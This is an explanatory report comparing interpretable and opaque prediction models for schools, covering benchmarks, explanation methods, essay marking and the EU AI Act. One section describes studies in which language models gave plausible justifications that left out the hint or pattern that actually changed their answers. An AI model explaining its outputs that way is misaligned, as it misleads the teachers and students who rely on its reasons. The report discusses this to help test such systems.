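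The district should withhold the test cohort's outcomes until every competitor has submitted its predictions. Otherwise a developer can tune its model to that cohort, even unintentionally.

### Life outcomes: complex models against four variables

The Fragile Families Challenge, which ran from March to August 2017, followed that last rule on a large scale. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviews with parents, teachers and the children, along with home visits and tests, produced 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the children's lives from birth to age 9.

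The organisers asked researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grade point average and whether the family had been evicted. Competitors received the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest. The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used complex machine-learning methods.

The organisers scored each entry with a version of R², which compares its errors with those of someone who predicts the average for every child:

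R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the training average)

An R² of 0 means that the model is no better than predicting the average, and 1 means that every prediction is exactly right. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means that the squared error is a fifth lower than when predicting the average, so the typical error is only about 11% lower.

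For comparison, the organisers built a benchmark using ordinary regression on four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the fourth was an age-9 measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only slightly better than this benchmark and many were worse, so the other 12,938 variables and the complex methods added little accuracy. A school could not simply adopt the benchmark, because scoring children by their mother's race would raise legal and ethical objections.

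The methods date from 2017 and today's might do better, but the pattern of errors gives reason to expect only a modest improvement. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than the best of them was to the actual outcomes, and nearly every team predicted poorly for the same children. Combining the teams' predictions did not help much. This suggests that the data lacked the information needed to predict those children's outcomes, which a better method could not supply. The hardest children to predict tended to be those with unusually high or low grades, and children with unusually low grades are the ones it is most important for an early-warning system to find.

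The gap in time is a stronger objection. The challenge mostly used data up to age 9 to predict outcomes at 15, whereas a high school's early-warning system can use last month's attendance to predict next year's results. Predictions should be more accurate over the shorter period, and there may be more for a complex model to find. Salganik and colleagues warn that predictability will vary with the outcome, the data and the time between them. They advise policymakers to find out whether a model can be accurate enough for its purpose, whether a complex model beats simple models or experts in that setting, and whether any improvement justifies the effort of building and understanding it.

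### What a student knows: Bayesian and deep knowledge tracing

Tutoring programs make a much shorter forecast, namely whether the student will answer the next question correctly. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method from the 1990s, does this with four probabilities for each skill, which Minn and Nkambou (2025) set out in *Enhanced Interpretable Knowledge Tracing for Students' Performance Prediction with Human-understandable Feature Space*:

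- *L*₀, the chance that the student knows the skill before practising;
- *T*, the chance of learning it at each opportunity to practise;
- *G*, the chance of a correct guess by a student who does not know it;
- *S*, the chance of a slip by a student who does.

If *L* is the current estimate that the student knows the skill, a correct answer changes it to

*L*(1 − *S*) / [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*]

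and a wrong answer changes it to

*LS* / [*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*)].

The program then accounts for learning from the attempt. If the first step gives *K*, the new estimate is *K* + (1 − *K*)*T*.

Take a student with *L* = 0.40 on a skill where *S* = 0.10, *G* = 0.20 and *T* = 0.15. A correct answer gives 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75, and the allowance for learning raises this to about 0.79. A wrong answer gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48), or about 0.08, which the same allowance raises to about 0.22. A teacher who wonders why the program sent a student back to fractions can repeat the calculation by hand.

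In its basic form, Bayesian knowledge tracing treats every question on a skill as equally hard and doesn't use a student's work on one skill to estimate their knowledge of another. In 2015 Piech and colleagues introduced deep knowledge tracing, which replaces the four probabilities with a neural network trained on students' sequences of answers across all skills. It was much more accurate than the basic Bayesian method, which made the opaque approach seem the obvious choice.

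Simpler methods soon matched the accuracy of neural networks. In 2016 Wilson and colleagues argued that a Bayesian form of item response theory predicted better than neural networks. Item response theory, a standard method in testing, estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty and bases its predictions on the difference between them. Minn and Nkambou compared all these methods, a later neural network (AKT-R) and their own interpretable model (EIKT) on three public datasets from tutoring software. The table gives each method's AUC for predicting a student's next answer.

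| Method | ASSISTments 2009–10 | ASSISTments 2012–13 | Cognitive Tutor Algebra 2005–06 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.651 | 0.623 | 0.642 | 0.638 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.721 | 0.713 | 0.784 | 0.739 |
| Bayesian item response theory | 0.750 | 0.744 | 0.812 | 0.768 |
| AKT-R (neural network) | 0.767 | 0.777 | 0.845 | 0.796 |
| EIKT (interpretable) | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.848 | 0.806 |

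The 0.10 difference in AUC between the first two rows is large, but much of it comes from useful information the basic Bayesian method leaves out rather than from its interpretability. The method ignores question difficulty. Item response theory includes it and has a higher AUC than deep knowledge tracing, while remaining easy to explain. EIKT goes further by combining five inputs: the skill, the Bayesian estimate of mastery, the question's difficulty on a ten-level scale, and the student's records of success on that skill and at that level of difficulty. It links them through probability tables that a person can inspect.

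EIKT's small lead over AKT-R is less secure. Nearly all of it comes from one dataset, and AKT-R is slightly ahead on another. EIKT's designers ran the test themselves, on data at least 13 years old, and tested on a random fifth of students at a time instead of a later cohort. AKT-R dates from 2020, so newer neural networks may do better. The results support the claim that an interpretable tutor model can come close to the accuracy of a good neural network, but they do not establish that it is more accurate.

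These figures measure how well a program predicts students' answers, not how much students learn. A program that predicts the next answer slightly better may choose better exercises or the same ones. A school comparing two tutoring programs should therefore also ask how often they would give the same student different work.

### Student records in general: additive models and sparse trees

Admissions, placement and early-warning models mostly work from a table with one row per student and one column per input. For such data, many of the strongest interpretable models are additive. An additive model gives each input a score through its own curve, and adds the scores:

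total = *b* + *f*₁(attendance) + *f*₂(marks) + *f*₃(suspensions) + …

Here *b* is a fixed starting value, and for a yes/no outcome a last step turns the total into a probability. The district's scorecard is a crude additive model in which each curve is a single step. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds its curves from many small decision trees, so they can bend to fit the data. It can also include terms for pairs of inputs, for instance if absences do more harm to students with low marks. A sparse tree instead sorts students through a short series of yes/no questions.

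Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets, tuning both groups thoroughly over 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for this kind of data. This contradicts the belief that only opaque models can be accurate, but an opaque model may still be more accurate on a particular dataset.

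A district must also decide which interpretable models to compare. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested such models on 216 datasets. On the 79 with yes/no outcomes, EBM had a slight advantage, while logistic regression, ordinary short trees and a method that searches for the best possible sparse tree had largely overlapping results. The researchers could not reliably predict from a dataset's properties which method would do best on it, so a district should try several, which takes little work. The study included no opaque models, so it does not measure how much accuracy a district would lose by choosing an interpretable one.

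Opaque models have improved quickly. LightGBM, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, was near the top of the results that *TabArena* (2025) published for a public benchmark of the same name. By the end of October 2026, 24 entries ranked above it, according to the leaderboard in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026). Most of them were tabular foundation models, which developers typically train in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. A school then supplies its past students' records and outcomes along with the new students' records, and the model predicts the new students' outcomes without further training. The school therefore has to keep those past records available, at least in processed form, for as long as it uses the model.

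The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which a method gains points by beating others on the same datasets. The table shows four of the methods that Cheng and colleagues list. The last three are single tuned models, and TabPFN-3.5 runs with its default settings. Each method has separate ratings for datasets where the outcome is a category (yes or no, or one of several classes) and datasets where it is a number.

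| Method | Category outcomes (38 datasets) | Numerical outcomes (13 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,845 | 2,144 |
| LightGBM (many trees) | 1,375 | 1,451 |
| EBM (interpretable) | 1,268 | 1,105 |
| Logistic or linear regression (interpretable) | 1,027 | 397 |

Under the usual Elo formula, a model that leads another by *d* points is expected to win a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. LightGBM should therefore beat EBM on about 65% of datasets with category outcomes and 88% of those with numerical outcomes, while TabPFN-3.5 should beat EBM on about 97% of datasets with category outcomes. For general tabular data, then, the best opaque models are now more accurate than the best-known interpretable one on almost all datasets, and the difference is more consistent when predicting a number, such as a mark, than a category.

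The performance gap is unlikely to be much smaller for schools with little data. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the technical report on that model, gives separate ratings for the benchmark's 36 smallest datasets, which have 500 to 10,000 training rows. On these, a foundation model called EXAONE-Tabular leads tuned LightGBM by 370 points, almost as much as its 385-point lead across all 51 datasets.

The same leaderboard shows why both models need tuning for a fair comparison. With default settings on category outcomes, EBM has a rating of 1,245 and LightGBM has 1,185. A developer who tunes only LightGBM and an advocate of interpretability who tunes only EBM will each find that their tuned model wins.

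Elo ratings show how often one method beats another but not by how much, which seriously limits their use to a school. A method that won every contest by 0.001 of AUC would rate as highly as one that won every contest by 0.1. The tests also resemble school use only loosely. BeyondArena, the benchmark introduced in *Beyond IID*, has tests on later periods and on groups absent from the training data. It covers logistic regression but not EBM. For category outcomes, LightGBM's expected win rate against logistic regression is about 88% on TabArena and 75% on BeyondArena, based on Cheng and colleagues' ratings for tuned and combined versions of both. One would expect such a drop if random splits overstate the advantage of flexible models, but the two benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the harder tests may explain only part of it.

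How much accuracy a school loses also depends on how simple the model has to be. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that an EBM's curves are often too jagged for a practitioner to check against what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative adds up a small number of terms, each a single smooth hill or dip over two inputs. With 15 terms, it reached an AUC of 0.824 on a diabetes dataset, compared with 0.831 for an EBM with pairs of inputs and 0.825 for plain logistic regression. On a second dataset the figures, in the same order, were 0.912, 0.929 and 0.907. The comparison was small and used mostly default settings, and Koike designed one of the methods. It still suggests that replacing jagged curves with smooth ones can reduce accuracy, though often not by much.

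Letting an EBM use pairs of inputs can make it much more accurate. On a dataset of bicycle rentals, Koike found that this halved the model's typical error, from about 100 to 49. A scorecard that a parent can add up by hand and an EBM with 40 curves and 20 pairs for an analyst to inspect could both count as interpretable, but they may differ in accuracy by more than the EBM and an opaque model do. A rule that requires an "interpretable model" should therefore say who must be able to understand the model and in how much detail.

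### Essay scores, where the gap may be larger

These benchmarks are of little use for judging essay marking, because an essay must be converted into numbers before an additive model can use it. A feature-based scorer measures, for example, length, spelling errors, range of vocabulary and linking words, and gives each a weight. A language model works directly from the text and proposes a mark, with or without being given examples of marked essays.

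Exam bodies usually compare such scorers by their agreement with human markers, and the standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point error counts four times as much as a one-point error. It then compares the total with the disagreement that chance would produce if both markers kept their overall distribution of marks but assigned them at random:

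kappa = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a teacher marks 100 essays, giving 10 essays a 1, 40 a 2, 40 a 3 and 10 a 4. Two scorers each give the same number of each mark as the teacher, and each agrees with the teacher on 70 essays. Chance alone would produce an average squared disagreement of 1.3. The first scorer is one point off on the other 30 essays, so its average squared disagreement is 0.3 and its kappa is 1 − 0.3/1.3 = 0.77. The second is one point off on 20 essays and two points off on 10, so its average is 0.6 and its kappa is 0.54, a difference that would be hidden if only the 70% exact agreement were reported.

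Kappa also depends on the spread of marks. If the teacher had given only five 1s, five 4s and 45 of each middle mark, the first scorer's 30 one-point errors would produce a kappa of 0.67. An exam body therefore cannot compare kappas from different exams. It should ask for the kappa between two human markers on the same essays, because a machine has little room to improve on this measure if it agrees with a marker about as often as a second marker would.

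Language models probably have a larger advantage here than with student records, because whether the evidence in an essay supports its conclusion is often central to the mark, and counts of words or errors don't capture that. A feature-based scorer's marks can still agree well with teachers' marks, because better writers tend to write longer essays with fewer mistakes. But these features only accompany quality, so students who learn the weights can raise their scores by adding length and linking words without improving the argument. The main merit of the interpretable model here may be that anyone can see that its criteria are poor.

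Newer methods, however, are not always better with text. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025) re-examined 238,892 college admissions essays written before ChatGPT. Earlier work had found that a simple linear model using fairly interpretable features of the essays strongly predicted information about the applicants. Newer methods did not meaningfully improve on this, and the researchers warn that language models could introduce bias that is hard to remove. Predicting facts about an applicant is a different task from judging an essay, so the result is weak evidence of how well either method would mark. Exam bodies still have reason to worry, because any scorer could pick up signs of a student's background and treat them as signs of quality.

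The accuracy advantage of a language model will vary with the question, the mark scheme and the age of the students, so an exam body has to measure it on its own papers. The essays should be new and unpublished, in case older ones were in the language model's training data. Two people should mark each essay independently. The exam body should run the language model several times on the same essay, because average agreement with human markers can hide inconsistent scores. It should also test a scorer that uses only essay length. If that scorer comes close to the commercial product, the product may add little beyond measuring length, and the mark scheme itself may reward longer essays.

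### What the difference is worth

A gap in accuracy affects students only through what the school does with the predictions. In the district example, the opaque model correctly flags 480 students and the scorecard 450. If support enables one in ten of these students to graduate on time when they otherwise would not have, the opaque model leads to 48 additional on-time graduations and the scorecard to 45. On these illustrative figures, using the interpretable model would mean three fewer students graduating on time each year.

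The scorecard can make up the difference if its visible reasons make the support effective enough. Support would have to work for 10.67% of the 450 students instead of 10% to reach 48 graduations, a relative improvement of 6.7%. This result does not depend on the assumption that support works for one student in ten, because the break-even improvement is (480 − 450) / 450 at any success rate. The earlier range of 4 to 56 students gives a break-even improvement between 1% and 12%.

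The district could also keep the scorecard and help more students. When it lowered the scorecard's threshold to flag 2,000 students instead of 1,000, it found 200 more true cases, or one for every five extra flags. Students just below the original threshold are probably at higher risk than those further down, so finding another 30 true cases should take at most about 150 extra tutoring places. If the opaque model's licence, testing and monitoring cost more than those places, the scorecard is better value even if nobody uses its explanations.

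The accuracy gap a district should expect between interpretable and opaque models depends on the task. For a yes/no forecast of a distant outcome from ordinary school records, the Fragile Families results suggest the gap is small, and a developer who claims otherwise should have to show it. A simple model with good inputs also seems able to predict a student's next answer in a tutoring program without losing much accuracy. An opaque model is more likely to do better at predicting an exact mark from a table of records, and the case for one is probably strongest in essay marking. The best opaque models are improving quickly at all of these tasks, so a district should repeat the comparison when its contract comes up for renewal.

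The benefit of interpretability is harder to estimate. Seeing the reasons for a student's score could plausibly make support more effective. A counsellor might call home or arrange transport if the student's points come from absences, or arrange tutoring if they come from a failed algebra course. But the factors in a scorecard are only correlated with the outcome. The student may be missing school because of bullying, which a counsellor who concentrates on attendance could overlook. A post-hoc explanation of the opaque model might also provide some of this benefit, if it is accurate enough.

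A trial could settle this by giving some counsellors the reasons students were flagged and others only the students' names, but it would need to detect a very small effect. It would need about 33,000 correctly flagged students in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 10.67% from one of 10%. That would take nearly 150 districts like this one for a year, so only a large state or a national ministry could run the trial.

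## Deciding when an opaque model may be used

If a fair comparison shows that an opaque model is more accurate, a school still has to decide whether the gain justifies using a model whose reasoning nobody can follow. Developers often argue that a post-hoc explanation supplies the missing reasons. That depends on what the explanation describes, which varies among the main methods.

### Three explanations of one prediction

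Take a student in the hypothetical district who has missed 14% of school days and failed a core course. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the district's opaque model uses only those two inputs. It gives this student a 62% risk of not graduating on time, against a district average of 10%, and the district flags anyone above 30%. For students who have failed a core course, the model's output varies with absences like this:

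| School days missed | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 20% | 22% | 60% | 62% | 64% | 66% | 68% |

Nobody could write out such a table in full for a model with hundreds of inputs, so an explanation method runs the model on selected inputs and summarises the results.

LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") explains an opaque model's prediction for one student. *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes how the method generates artificial students whose records differ slightly from the real student's, and gives more weight to the most similar ones. It then trains an interpretable model, such as a linear regression, to reproduce the opaque model's predictions for these artificial students. The interpretable model's weights are the explanation.

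Suppose LIME varies only this student's absences, counts all the artificial students equally and fits a straight line. Each extra percentage point of missed days then adds 1 point of risk if LIME uses students at 12%, 14% and 16%, but about 4.2 points if it uses all seven columns. Whoever sets up LIME chooses the width of the neighbourhood, and can therefore make absences look either minor or serious here. Neither line shows the jump in risk between 10% and 12%, which a counsellor would most like to know about.

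SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) calculates how much each input contributes to the difference between the model's prediction for the student and its average prediction. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. The calculation requires the model's average output when only some of the inputs are known and the rest are filled in with other students' values. For example, these averages might be 10% with neither input known, 20% with only the absences, 26% with only the failed course, and 62% with both.

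Absences add 10 points if they are counted first and 36 if they are counted after the failed course, so their share is the average, 23. The failed course adds 16 points if it is counted first and 42 if it is counted second, so its share is 29. The two shares add up to 52 points, the gap between 10% and 62%. The number of combinations doubles with every extra input, so practical versions of SHAP estimate the shares from a sample of combinations.

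SHAP divides a prediction among the model's inputs, which is different from forecasting what a change in one input would do. It attributes 23 points to absences, but the table shows that cutting absences to 10% would lower the prediction by 40 points. A counsellor could easily misread the 23 points as the amount by which risk would fall if the student came to school more often.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would alter the result. If absences are varied in steps of two percentage points, this student would need to cut them from 14% to 10%, which would lower the risk to 22% and remove the flag. A method called DiCE ("diverse counterfactual explanations") looks for several such changes. It might also report that the student would not have been flagged if they had passed the course, which is true but of little use unless the school offers a retake.

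Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use a loan example in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* to show that people tend to read more into a counterfactual than it guarantees. A bank rejects a 32-year-old who has $4,000 in her account and suggests she increase it to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply in two years. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would not hurt and that being two years older will not matter. Both assumptions can be false for a complex model, and she has no way of knowing whether they are. A student told to reduce absences to 10% would likewise assume that 8% is at least as good and that the target will still hold next term.

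SHAP attributes the larger share of the prediction to the failed course, which points a counsellor towards tutoring, while the first counterfactual involves only attendance. Both calculations are correct, but a school that receives only one may not realise that another method would have suggested a different response.

### How far the methods agree, and which ones educators trust

Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, measured this disagreement using data from real students. They trained a neural network for each of five online courses at EPFL, a Swiss university, to predict who would pass. The inputs were 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as how regularly a student worked and how much of each video they watched. They then applied five explanation methods to 100 students per course: LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE, and the contrastive explanation method (CEM),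 which finds what must be absent from a student's record for the prediction to stay the same. They converted every result into importance scores between 0 and 1 to compare the methods.

The scores clustered by explanation method, so changing the method altered the apparent reasons more than switching to another course with different students and a different network. On a signal-processing course, LIME put all the importance on the second half of the course, whereas CEM also picked out behaviour in the first weeks. The two versions of SHAP agreed closely, as they should, and DiCE was fairly close to them. LIME was furthest from the rest.

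Some of this disagreement comes from the study's design. LIME selects only a few inputs, and counterfactuals do not naturally produce importance scores, so the researchers had to derive them. They also had no independent record of what the networks relied on, so they could not tell which method was wrong. They checked whether explanations of performance in week 5 picked up the earlier weeks that taught the necessary skills, and the three methods they tested did so in part. But a network could predict well while ignoring the curriculum, so a match with the curriculum does not show that an explanation is accurate. The disagreement matters for regulation because a developer who chooses the explanation method has a large influence over the reasons a school will see.

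Correlated inputs can also make rankings of input importance unstable. Students with many absences tend to have low marks, so a model can rely on either and predict about equally well. Training the same model again from a different random start may change which input ranks as most important. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that with correlated inputs no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. One option is to give up completeness and report such inputs as tied. Retraining can also change the points on a scorecard, but those points are at least the ones that produced the student's score.

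The 2023 study suggests that educators cannot be relied on to notice a bad explanation. Swamy, Du and colleagues showed 21 university educators three unlabelled explanations for each of two courses. One came from LIME, one from SHAP, and the third was a decoy in which the researchers had switched some signs of success into signs of failure. The published percentages correspond to 42 choices, of which 12 (29%) went to the decoy, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random. Only three of the 21 educators chose the same method for both courses.

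The researchers suggest that educators trusted whatever confirmed their existing beliefs. The evidence for this is weak, because the inputs educators had named beforehand matched the explanation they chose only about a quarter of the time. The sample was also small and drawn largely from the researchers' own networks, and the explanations were averages for a whole course. A counsellor who knows the student may do better. Still, 18 of the 21 educators could think of at least one way to improve a course from what they saw. People can therefore find an explanation useful without being able to tell whether it is accurate, which makes user satisfaction a poor test of an explanation.

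### Models built to be interpretable

After these results, Swamy's *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) turns from explaining opaque networks to designing networks that are easier to understand. One design, InterpretCC, selects a small set of inputs for each student and predicts from only those. Swamy reports that it produces concise explanations without losing accuracy. Another design, MultiModN, handles different kinds of data in separate modules, one after another, so that a person can see what each contributes.

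Such designs avoid LIME's main weakness because they show the inputs the prediction used, whereas LIME only estimates them. They are still less interpretable than a scorecard. A counsellor can see that InterpretCC used a student's quiz attempts and ignored the videos, but not how the network turned those attempts into a probability. Depending on how the model selects inputs, an ignored input may also have affected which others it picked. A developer who offers such a model as "interpretable" should have to say which steps from inputs to output a person can follow. Additive models and the tutoring model EIKT let people follow more of these steps.

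### Whether a language model's reasons for a grade are the real ones

A language model can mark an essay and write a fluent explanation of the mark. The explanation looks like a teacher's comment, but it comes from the same process as the mark, and nothing guarantees that it describes what determined the mark.

Experiments on other tasks give reason to doubt models' explanations of their own answers. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, added hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%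 of the time.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and picking an answer differs from judging an essay. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether a model's comments explain the grades it gives. A supplier who claims that its product's comments explain its marks should therefore have to show this with that product.

A language model writes its text from beginning to end, so its comment on an essay can influence the mark only if the comment comes first. Even then, the essay's length or dialect may have influenced both the comment and the mark.

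An exam body can test for this by changing one thing at a time. Suppose it takes 200 essays and adds to each a paragraph that repeats earlier points, for which the mark scheme gives no credit. The product raises the mark on 60 of them. The new comment cites better evidence or reasoning in 54 of those cases and mentions the extra length in 6. Some marks would have risen anyway, because the product's marks vary from run to run. If 20 marks also rise when the exam body resubmits the unaltered essays, the padding probably accounts for about 40 of the 60 increases, and the comments mention it in at most 6 of those. The exam body can also correct a fault that a comment cites. If the comment cites an unsupported conclusion, adding the support should raise the mark.

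The supplier can make part of the process easier to follow by having the language model score each criterion separately, then using ordinary software to combine the scores using published weights. A student could then see that the essay lost four marks for structure and none for spelling, although the reason for the structure score would remain uncertain.

How much this matters depends on the use. In formative assessment, a comment can be useful even if it did not affect the mark, because the student and teacher can check whether the conclusion really lacks support. In summative assessment, a student who disputes a grade by answering the comment may be arguing against something that never affected the result. The exam body would do better to have a person re-mark the essay.

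### What Articles 13 and 15 of the AI Act require

Articles 13 and 15 of the EU AI Act do not prescribe a type of model. Article 13(1) requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (European Commission, *Article 13*, amended text). Article 15(1) requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must declare a system's accuracy and how they measured it. *Explainable AI in education*, a report prepared for the Commission, also concludes that the Act does not explicitly require AI to be explainable (Bellas, Ooge et al., 2025).

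People have disagreed for years about whether the Act indirectly rules out opaque models. According to *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, which examined the Act while it was still a proposal, some argued that developers would have to replace opaque models with transparent ones, while others argued that post-hoc explanations might help developers comply.

The word "interpret" in Article 13 can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, a counsellor can interpret a risk of 62% by knowing what it predicts, how often such predictions are right and for which students they are unreliable. On the broad reading, the counsellor must also know why this student got 62%. The rest of Article 13 supports the narrow reading. It requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which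 implies that some lawful systems have no such ability. However, staff who know only a system's error rate can hardly oversee it properly or give students the reasons the Act elsewhere entitles them to, which supports the broad reading.

*The Attribution Impossibility* argues that developers who rely on SHAP rankings from a single model fail Article 13(1) when inputs are correlated. This claim is too broad, because a developer can help deployers interpret a score without ranking the inputs. The concern is fair, though, for developers whose compliance file consists mainly of a SHAP chart.

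Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, not the highest available, so a developer cannot argue that it obliges a school to replace a scorecard with a slightly more accurate opaque model. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that when the Commission published its draft on classification in May 2026, it had yet to publish its guidance on complying with the high-risk duties. In the meantime, ministries and schools that want a rule about types of model will have to write their own.

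### Three policies on opaque models

One policy is to use interpretable models by default and make the developer prove that an opaque one is worth having. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case for this policy in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the opaque model could replace it. Suppose an opaque model flags 1,000 students, and the simple model used to explain it agrees on 90% of them. The other 100 receive reasons from a model that would not have flagged them, and nobody can tell which students they are.

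Rudin also rejects the assumption that interpretability usually reduces accuracy. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) formalizes this point. If the best available model has an error of *L*, and a school will tolerate a small extra error *ε*, it can use any model whose error is at most *L* + *ε*. There are often many such models, and if any of them is interpretable, the school can use it without losing more accuracy than it will tolerate. The developer is best placed to search for an interpretable model but has a commercial reason not to. In Rudin's view, an interpretable model that is slightly less accurate at first may even become the more accurate one, because people can see its faults and correct the data.

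This policy is strongest for tables of student records and weakest for essays, where the interpretable alternative may do little more than count words. The policy can also fall short of its own aims. Fazelpour cites research in which people lost trust in predictions after learning that they came from a simple decision tree.

A second policy would permit any model whose explanations pass tests. Its supporters hold that the student needs correct information about one decision, and that banning opaque models gives up more than necessary to provide it. Günther and colleagues blame many of the problems with explanations on providers, who leave users to work out what the explanations mean. They propose that each explanation come with a card stating when it holds. In one example, the card for a loan applicant recommends building up savings of 100 marks. It also states that larger savings would work,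 and that opening a checking account or changing jobs could invalidate the advice. A school's version could read: "Missing 10% of days or fewer will remove the flag, provided you do not fail another core course. A suspension may bring it back."

A card like that would be much better than a chart of SHAP values. However, the loan example explains a decision tree, which people can often read directly, so it does not show that developers could write equally clear cards for a large ensemble. It is also uncertain which methods would pass. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) rates SHAP 4 out of 5 for stability and both LIME and DiCE 1. These ratings are expert judgements that began as scores suggested by ChatGPT, not measurements, and Günther and colleagues think SHAP may be unstable on complex models. Because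 results differ so much between methods, a developer could try five and submit whichever passes. A regulator adopting this policy would need to fix the method, its settings and the pass mark in advance.

The third policy permits any model whose outcomes pass tests. The philosopher Alex John London, writing about medicine, argues that accuracy and reliability matter more than understanding, and that testing a model on varied groups of patients can achieve much of what people want from interpretability. The economist Diane Coyle makes a related argument about government in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*. She expects the most useful models for complex problems to be opaque, so accountability will nearly always mean monitoring their results. On this view, students are better off with a model that makes fewer mistakes, even if those mistakes are harder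 to explain.

Coyle also identifies the main practical weakness, which is that governments do surprisingly little monitoring of this kind. Her example is the algorithm that set British school grades in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. It gave most weight to each school's past results, which held down the best pupils at schools that had usually done badly, and the government abandoned it within days. The algorithm would probably have passed a test for grade inflation alone. The fault lay in its aim, so explaining the formula to each pupil would not have fixed it, but publishing the aim beforehand might have, because statisticians could then have warned of the consequences.

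Outcome tests also require outcomes that can be observed. A tutoring program can record within minutes whether a student answered correctly, but a university never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have done.

### How people use the model

All three policies rely on assessing the model, or the model and its explanation, but students are affected by the decisions people make with it. Fazelpour objects that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability leaves out these decisions. A less accurate model can lead to more accurate decisions if staff understand it well enough to catch its errors.

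For the district's early-warning list, the scorecard's 1,000 flags include 450 students who are truly at risk, and the opaque model's 1,000 include 480. Suppose counsellors can see the scorecard's points and notice that 100 flags rest on wrong or outdated records, with only 5 of those students at risk. They replace the 100 with other students who worry them, 40 of whom are at risk. The scorecard's list now contains 485 at-risk students. The opaque model's list stays at 480 if the counsellors leave it alone because they cannot see why it flagged anyone.

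The opposite could also happen, with counsellors persuading themselves to dismiss correct flags. Fazelpour notes that some post-hoc explanations have made experts rely more on an AI's output and check it less. Most of the research behind the argument comes from medicine, social services and studies of teamwork, so it shows that the effect can be large but not which direction it takes in schools. The sensible response is to pilot each model with the staff who will use it and compare the final decisions.

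Fazelpour adds that an update can raise a model's overall accuracy while introducing errors in cases where staff had learned to trust it. The results of a pilot may therefore no longer apply after the model is updated.

### A decision procedure

The three policies conflict less if the consequences for students determine which one applies. A school could work through four steps and record the answer to each:

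1. Stakes: what could a student lose through a wrong output, and can the student decline to use the system?
2. Reversibility: how soon would someone notice the error, and could the student recover what was lost?
3. Measured gain: how much better are decisions made with the opaque model than with the best interpretable one, and is that more than a minimum the school set beforehand?
4. Explanation quality: does the explanation match the model in use, survive trivial changes to the input, and mean what its readers take it to mean?

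If the stakes are low and errors are easy to reverse, the school may use any model whose outcomes pass tests. In all other cases, it uses an interpretable model unless the opaque one passes both the third and fourth steps. For essays, there may be no adequate interpretable model, so the school compares the opaque model with human markers. If a language model's marks closely match theirs but its reasons are unreliable, the school could still use it as a check and send an essay to a second person when the model's mark differs from the teacher's.

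| | Admissions ranker | Practice-question recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A strong applicant loses a place | A student gets an unhelpful question |
| Reversibility | Poor: the applicant may wait a year | Good: the student can skip it |
| Gain the school must show | Better than the interpretable model | Not materially worse |
| Tests of explanations | Required | Optional |

Suppose a university has 5,000 applicants but only enough staff to read 2,000 applications, and must choose between an interpretable model and an opaque one to shortlist them. It has no results for rejected applicants, so it asks two admissions officers to read a random 500 applications in full, without seeing either model's scores. They agree that 100 applicants deserve a place. Each model shortlists 200 of the 500. The interpretable model's shortlist includes 85 of the 100 strong applicants and the opaque model's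 includes 89, with 81 on both. The models therefore differ on 12 strong applicants, and a rough 95% range for the opaque model's gain is 4 ± 1.96 × √12, or from 3 fewer to 11 more. Because this range includes zero, the university has not shown a gain and uses the interpretable model. Even a clear gain would only have shown that the opaque model agreed more closely with the officers, who may themselves be biased.

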